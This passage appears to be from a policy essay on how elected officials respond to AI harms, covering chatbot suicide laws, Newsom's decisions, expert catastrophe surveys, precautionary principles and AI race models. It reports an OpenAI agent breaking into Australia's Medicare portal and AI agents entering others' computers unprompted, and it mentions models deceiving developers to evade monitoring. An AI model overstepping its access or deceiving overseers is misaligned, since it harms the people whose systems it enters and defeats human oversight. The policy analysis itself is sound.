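In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility. In September 2025 Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a US Senate subcommittee.

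Three months after Garcia sued, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, which Garcia supported. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell children that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in *SB 1119* (2026). New York had passed a narrower law on companion chatbots earlier in 2025.

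The theory predicts this pattern for diffuse harm. Suicides linked to chatbots happen one at a time, in different places, and for months they were invisible to officials. The lawsuits named the victims and published parts of their conversations, which made the deaths attributable. Legislators then acted quickly, and by July 2026 California's Senate had passed two more bills on companion chatbots, *SB 300* (2026) by 38 votes to 0 and SB 1119 by 39 to 0.

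SB 243, the chatbot law, also lets people sue a company that injures them by breaking it, while only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53's rules on catastrophes. California therefore gave stronger enforcement to a harm that kills people one at a time than to one that might kill thousands. This fits the broad claim that officials respond to victims they can see, but not the narrower claim that the single catastrophe comes first.

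The parents' testimony had less effect on the governor than on the legislature. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots could not foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm. He said the bill might lead to a total ban on children using the products. A governor whose main fear was blame from grieving parents would have signed both. A governor weighing expected harm might have vetoed AB 1064 if chatbots help more children than they hurt, but nobody knew whether they did.

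Five of Newsom's decisions show a pattern:

| Bill | Harm | Burden on companies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophe | Heavy | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophe | Light | Signed |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Harm to children from chatbots | Heavy | Vetoed |
| SB 243 (2025) | Harm to children from chatbots | Moderate | Signed |
| SB 7 (2025) | Automated decisions about workers | Heavy | Vetoed |

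The burden a bill put on companies predicts all five of Newsom's decisions. The kind of harm does not, because he both signed and vetoed bills on catastrophes and on children. But these are prominent cases, not a random sample, and he has sometimes imposed heavy duties on technology companies. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a video with a faked recording of Kamala Harris's voice, and Newsom promised within days to make such videos illegal. In September he signed a law that required large platforms to block some election deepfakes, but a federal judge later struck it down. Newsom's promise followed a single vivid event, but it was also a chance to take credit for opposing Musk.

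### Laws on scattered harms

The number of state laws on AI rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, according to Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues' *Regulating AI* (2026). California's SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from AI, passed in 2025, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind. States therefore passed more than a hundred laws on other aspects of AI before they passed one on catastrophes.

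Some of those laws dealt with very diffuse harms. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a law in 2024 requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Pritzker signed a law against AI discrimination in employment the same year, and another in 2025 banning companies from offering therapy through AI. Tennessee and Ohio have told school districts to adopt policies on AI use. Applicants rejected by a biased program seldom learn why, so few of the people these laws protect could have blamed a governor.

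The laws count against the prediction that executives act on scattered harm only after a lawsuit, an investigation or a campaign has connected the victims, but less than they seem to. Civil rights groups had already campaigned against biased software for years, and discrimination was already illegal, which made a new rule easier to pass. Governors were also reluctant. Polis signed with a letter asking legislators to improve the law, and in 2025 the legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Glenn Youngkin, the governor of Virginia, vetoed a similar bill in March 2025.

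Most states now have laws against sexual deepfakes. The harm is less diffuse than it may seem, because the person in a fake image is an identified victim who can testify.

What officials discuss before they legislate is a further test. Migineishvili and colleagues examined reports by AI committees in 18 states, which governors or legislatures had set up to study the subject. They compared the risks in the reports with those in 65 research documents:

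| Risk | Share of state reports that mention it | Share of research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

Only about three of the 18 reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. This suggests that officials were not preoccupied with one dramatic disaster, but mentions are a rough measure of concern, since they take little effort and the study counted a passing remark the same as a whole chapter. Many of the committees were considering how their own state agencies should use AI, which naturally raises questions of discrimination and privacy. Most of the reports also date from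 2023 to early 2025, before models could do much of what now worries governments. The theory also predicts that officials will neglect a rare danger before anything visible happens.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning tougher rules on AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

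This is the clearest case of an elected leader responding to a warning shot from AI. The response was out of proportion to the damage, as the theory predicts, but it was proportionate to what the government had learned, which was that an agent could get into a public health system without anyone telling officials for three months. A leader who cared only about expected harm would also have wanted stricter rules after that.

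Blame may explain why Australia reacted more strongly to the July break-in at Hugging Face than the White House did. Hugging Face is a private company, and Americans could hold OpenAI responsible. Australians expect their government to protect their health records, so Albanese would have taken more of the blame for a worse breach. He also had less to lose by being strict, because OpenAI is an American company and few Australian jobs depend on it.

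The three American state laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report a breach like this one. A model that escapes control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a minor data breach falls far short of the $1 billion damage threshold. The laws would require a report if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Otherwise a governor might find out months later, as Albanese did.

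## Would a government that minimised expected harm also put an AI catastrophe first?

A leader who puts an AI catastrophe first out of fear of blame may still be making the right choice. In the earlier example, the governor would have saved more lives by working on the chatbots than by preventing the water attack, but if the attack had been much deadlier, preventing it would have saved more. The right choice therefore depends largely on how large and how likely the worst AI disasters are.

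### When the largest disasters matter most

Some quantities, such as human height, have thin tails, meaning that extreme cases are so rare that they hardly affect the total. Others have fat tails, meaning that extreme cases are much more common. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, gives the example of American share prices, which rose by 50.3% in their best month between 1871 and 2021. If monthly changes had followed the same bell-shaped pattern as height, the largest rise would have been about 16%. Pandemics, earthquakes and wars also have fat tails, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, argue that catastrophic risks generally do.

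Nobody knows whether the death tolls of AI disasters follow a thin-tailed or a fat-tailed distribution. In this invented example, a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a 1% chance of happening in any year. A disaster ten times as deadly is 100 times less likely if the tail is thin, but only five times less likely if it is fat.

| Deaths | Yearly chance, thin tail | Expected deaths a year | Yearly chance, fat tail | Expected deaths a year |
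|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 0.04% | 40 |
| 1 million | 0.000001% | 0.01 | 0.008% | 80 |
| 10 million | 0.00000001% | 0.001 | 0.0016% | 160 |
| Total | | 11 | | 310 |

Suppose the chatbots still kill 200 people a year, and a given sum of money would remove the same share of either harm. A government that minimised expected harm would then start with the chatbots if the tail is thin and with the disasters if it is fat. In the fat-tailed case, fear of blame would also lead it to start with the disasters.

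More than half of the expected deaths in the fat-tailed case come from a disaster with a 1 in 62,500 chance of happening in any year. A government could learn almost nothing about that probability from years of ordinary incidents, so it would have to rely on theory and expert judgement.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

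The experts judged 24 risks, but each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions against AI risks, then assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

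| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Companies or states racing each other | 16.6% | 7% |

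Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With them, five still did, including environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

These answers support putting catastrophe first, but the experts were not considering only sudden disasters. Their definition, unlike those in the three state laws, did not require the harm to come from a single event. Inequality, environmental damage and the concentration of power would probably build up over years, and a leader trying to avoid blame would have little reason to act on them quickly.

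The definition also makes it hard to turn the percentages into expected deaths, because either 1 million deaths or a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. At the car regulator's value of $6.1 million a life, that loss is equivalent to about 16,400 deaths. A 12% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean 120,000 expected deaths or the equivalent of about 2,000.

Even the lower reading can justify a lot of spending. Precautions against weapons and cyberattacks cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe by nine percentage points. If each catastrophe cost only $100 billion, that cut would reduce expected losses by $9 billion. But the experts did not say which precautions would achieve it or what they would cost, so the study ranks dangers without showing which spending would reduce harm the most.

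The percentages may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The percentages are averages, which a few very worried people can raise. They also can't be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories. But the experts answered before Anthropic announced Mythos, so some might give higher figures now.

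Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. According to Saeri and colleagues, the tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although at least one counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people. If all the estimates refer to a disaster of that size, the expected number of deaths worldwide is between 80,000 and 2.8 million.

Whether catastrophe still comes first at these lower estimates depends on whose lives the government counts. Suppose familiar AI harms kill 10,000 Americans a year, or 50,000 over five years. A president who counted every life in the world equally would put the catastrophe first even at the lowest estimate. But 800 million deaths is about one person in ten, and at that rate some 34 million Americans would die. A president who counted only American lives would put the catastrophe first only if its chance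 were above about 0.15%, a threshold within the forecasters' range.

### Sunstein's principle

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who described probability neglect, has tried to say what governments should do when the odds are this unclear. In its simplest form, the precautionary principle tells them to act against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it is real. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued for a version limited to catastrophes, for three reasons:

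- People sometimes fail to see how large the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss is, even when its probability is small.
- Politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to pay for precautions now and the benefits would come in the distant future.
- Sometimes people can describe a disaster but cannot say how likely it is.

The last of these conditions is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds in 1921. Sunstein applied the idea to AI in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*. He asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

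A government in this position could use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second is the sensible choice. Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends the rule only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The threat must also be credible.

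An article in Lawfare describes AI as a prime example of a technology that warrants this approach. Sunstein is more cautious about it, because avoiding every worst case from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which people care about. A society that spent heavily on preventing every catastrophe with unknown odds might have no money left to address serious harms that were 90% likely.

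Sunstein concludes that maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding that option does not mean giving up much. By that standard, testing models before release is easier to defend than banning them. But he thinks strong protection is reasonable when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

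Scholars once offered nuclear power and genetically modified crops as good cases for the rule, but Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. Germany's nuclear phase-out shows the harm such caution can do.

### Arguments against the principle

Phillips-Robins objects that governments cannot avoid using probabilities. A person who insists that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but still takes the train, is treating that chance as small. A government that does nothing about AI is making a similar bet. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but this does not mean the dogs know the odds.

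Phillips-Robins also argues that the principle gives no guidance when there are dangers on both sides. AI might design cures for terrible diseases or it might destroy humanity, so both allowing it and banning it have a terrible worst case. The principle also gives no basis for choosing between two partial remedies, since neither removes the worst case entirely. Phillips-Robins would have agencies compare costs and benefits as they do for other rules. When the case for a rule rests on a small chance of an enormous loss, they would explain in words why the rule makes sense.

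Break-even analysis, which Sunstein recommends when the uncertainty has limits, avoids part of this dispute. Suppose a rule for AI companies costs $2 billion a year and the catastrophe it guards against would cost $10 trillion. The rule is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points. Officials would only need to judge whether a cut of that size was plausible, without knowing the chance itself.

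A government minimising expected harm should also count the benefits lost when a rule delays AI. If a rule delayed medical uses of AI by a year and 50,000 people died as a result, it would have to cut the chance of a disaster that killed 1 million people by more than five percentage points to save lives overall. If the disaster would kill 100 million, a cut of more than 0.05 points would be enough. People who disagree about slowing AI therefore often disagree as much about how bad the worst case would be as about how likely it is.

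Comparing costs and benefits can also give absurd results. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, with fat enough tails and some standard assumptions, a society should spend almost everything it has to prevent a catastrophe. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, and at Posner's figure even a 1 in a million chance of that would count as a cost of $600 million. Anyone could then block a project by suggesting that it might end the world.

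Phillips-Robins's answer is to trust extreme claims less, because an estimate that a policy will save billions of lives probably contains a mistake, while an estimate that it will save ten may well be right. This is a good reason to ignore far-fetched disasters, but not to ignore an AI catastrophe. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers without being told to, and even the sceptical forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe within a few years at 1 in 10,000 or more.

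### Disasters nobody remembers

A danger can be large enough to deserve priority and still get little attention. In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), Duke law professor Jonathan Wiener gives three reasons why societies neglect rare catastrophes.

People may do too little to prevent an unprecedented disaster for three reasons. The first is the unavailability heuristic, the reverse of the availability heuristic, since no examples of such a disaster come to mind. The second is mass numbing, the tendency for feelings not to grow in proportion to the number of victims. The third is underdeterrence, in which the threat of punishment has too little effect. For example, a company has little reason to fear a lawsuit over a disaster that would destroy the courts.

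Wiener's lecture "The Tragedy of the Uncommons" takes its name from the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin something they share, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. Wiener explained that societies can overcome that problem by learning from experience. They cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened and might happen only once. He considers this the best argument for acting in advance, ahead of uncertainty about the odds.

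Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern. The evidence on AI mostly fits. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, and the state reports that Migineishvili and colleagues examined never mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, although the research on AI does.

This counts against the idea that politicians are obsessed with an AI catastrophe, at least before one has happened. But Wiener does not favour every precaution, because steps against one catastrophe can make another more likely. The sudden restrictions on Mythos in June 2026 may be an example, because they kept the model from defenders as well as attackers.

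### When no voter is left

Fear of blame is a particularly poor guide to the largest disasters. A leader can lose office only once, so beyond a certain size, a larger disaster can do the leader little more political damage. Suppose the public's reaction is 100 for every disaster in the fat-tailed example and the governor takes 0.8 of it. The expected blame is 0.8 for the disaster that kills 1,000 people and about 0.0013 for the one that kills 10 million. The larger disaster contributes 16 times as many expected deaths but only about 1/600 as much expected blame.

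Human extinction would bring a leader no blame, because no voters would be left to assign it. Leaders have other reasons to prevent extinction, including their own survival, but the claim about elected executives is not about those motives. People who care about future generations think extinction is much worse than a disaster that kills most of humanity, because it would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Blame therefore falls furthest short of harm for the disaster that some researchers consider the most important.

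A government avoiding blame and one minimising expected harm could therefore both say they put an AI catastrophe first but mean different kinds of catastrophe. The first would concentrate on an attack that kills hundreds or thousands, because most voters would survive and could blame the government, while the second might work on a less likely loss of control over AI that could kill billions.

Their policies would still overlap. Phillips-Robins argues that measures against catastrophes generally guard against extinction too, and a safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a small amount of a deadly virus would also stop it from helping to start a pandemic. The overlap is smaller for an AI system that deceives its developers, because protections against human criminals may do little to stop it. The state laws cover this danger, but their threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries suits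 a much smaller disaster.

### What earlier shocks changed

Some people who worry about AI hope that a warning shot will close this gap by giving the public the vivid example it lacks. Past disasters show that a shock can do this, though the result depends heavily on what people had prepared beforehand.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. These events led to more discussion of policy where an organised group was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers who wanted safer buildings used each large earthquake to press their case. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, and Congress mostly talked about relief. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska in 1989 ended that deadlock, and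 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, contains ten case studies of crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that disguised inaction to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. The same event could also lead to different rules in different countries. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all of its reactors, while France kept most of its reactors running. The book favours permanent expert bodies that investigate a crisis before politicians settle on a remedy, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes.

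International agreements depend even more on preparation:

| Event | What was already in place | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | An international nuclear agency, but no harm outside the United States | American reforms and no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The same agency, trusted by both sides in the Cold War | Two treaties within five months |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Talks led by the United Nations, and substitutes for the chemicals responsible | A binding treaty in 1987 |
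| Covid-19, 2020 | An international health agency, but a bitter dispute about the origin of the virus | An agreement in 2025, without the United States |

Even a fast response may not address the underlying danger. The two treaties after Chernobyl required countries to report nuclear accidents and arranged help for those affected. They dealt with the Soviet Union's attempt to hide the explosion, which had angered its neighbours, not with the faults in the reactor. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants came only in 1994.

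An AI incident would probably be harder to interpret than Chernobyl. Investigators traced the radiation to one reactor, but after an attack using an AI system, the developer, the company that deployed it and the user could all blame each other. There is also no AI agency that both the United States and China trust.

Governments could also draw the wrong lesson from a warning shot, as politicians did when they responded to the Colgan crash and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 with measures that would not have prevented them. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital, governments might restrict who could use such models but do nothing about the separate danger of a model that deceives its own developer. People might conclude from a small incident that AI disasters are easy to survive. Or leaders might change nothing, as the White House did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

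### A race that a disaster does not stop

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a warning shot would not slow a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. In Tan's model, the winner takes almost everything, and a catastrophe would ruin both the winner and the loser.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two countries are racing to release an AI system. The first to release gains 100 if its system is safe, and the other gets nothing. There is a 20% chance that the system causes a disaster, in which case each country loses 1,000. If a country goes first, its expected result is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120. If it lets its rival go first, its expected result is −200. So it goes first, although it expects a loss.

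| | Result of going first | Result if the rival goes first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs 1,000, with a 20% chance | −120 | −200 | 80 |
| Disaster costs 10,000, with a 20% chance | −1,920 | −2,000 | 80 |
| Disaster costs 1,000, with a 50% chance | −450 | −500 | 50 |

Making the disaster ten times as harmful doesn't change the advantage of going first, because each country suffers the disaster whoever goes first. A warning shot might convince both countries that the chance of disaster was 50% instead of 20%, which would shrink that advantage but not remove it.

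The result assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway, that its system would be just as dangerous, and that the loser gets nothing. If the rival were more careful and its system had only a 10% chance of causing a disaster, waiting would be better, with an expected loss of 100 compared with 120 for going first. If neither country released a system, both would end up with 0, which is better than any result in the table. An agreement that each could verify would therefore help both, and a warning shot might persuade them to negotiate one. Tan mentions a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the countries agree before the race begins and the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of winning.

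Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives once a race is under way. One is to penalise only the side that causes a disaster. In this example, a penalty above 400 would make waiting the better choice. The other is to share the prize, so that the side that comes second loses less. Both would be hard to enforce between rival governments.

Requests from within AI companies in 2026 fit this picture of a race that no one can leave on their own. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block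 risky training, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

Trump called the danger a hoax, and Bessent said the laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). His suspicion is reasonable, since rules that delay everyone can protect the companies that are ahead. But in Tan's model, a company that slowed down alone would gain nothing if its rivals carried on, so a company that could slow down might still not do so. American laws could remove that problem between American companies, but not between them and their Chinese competitors.
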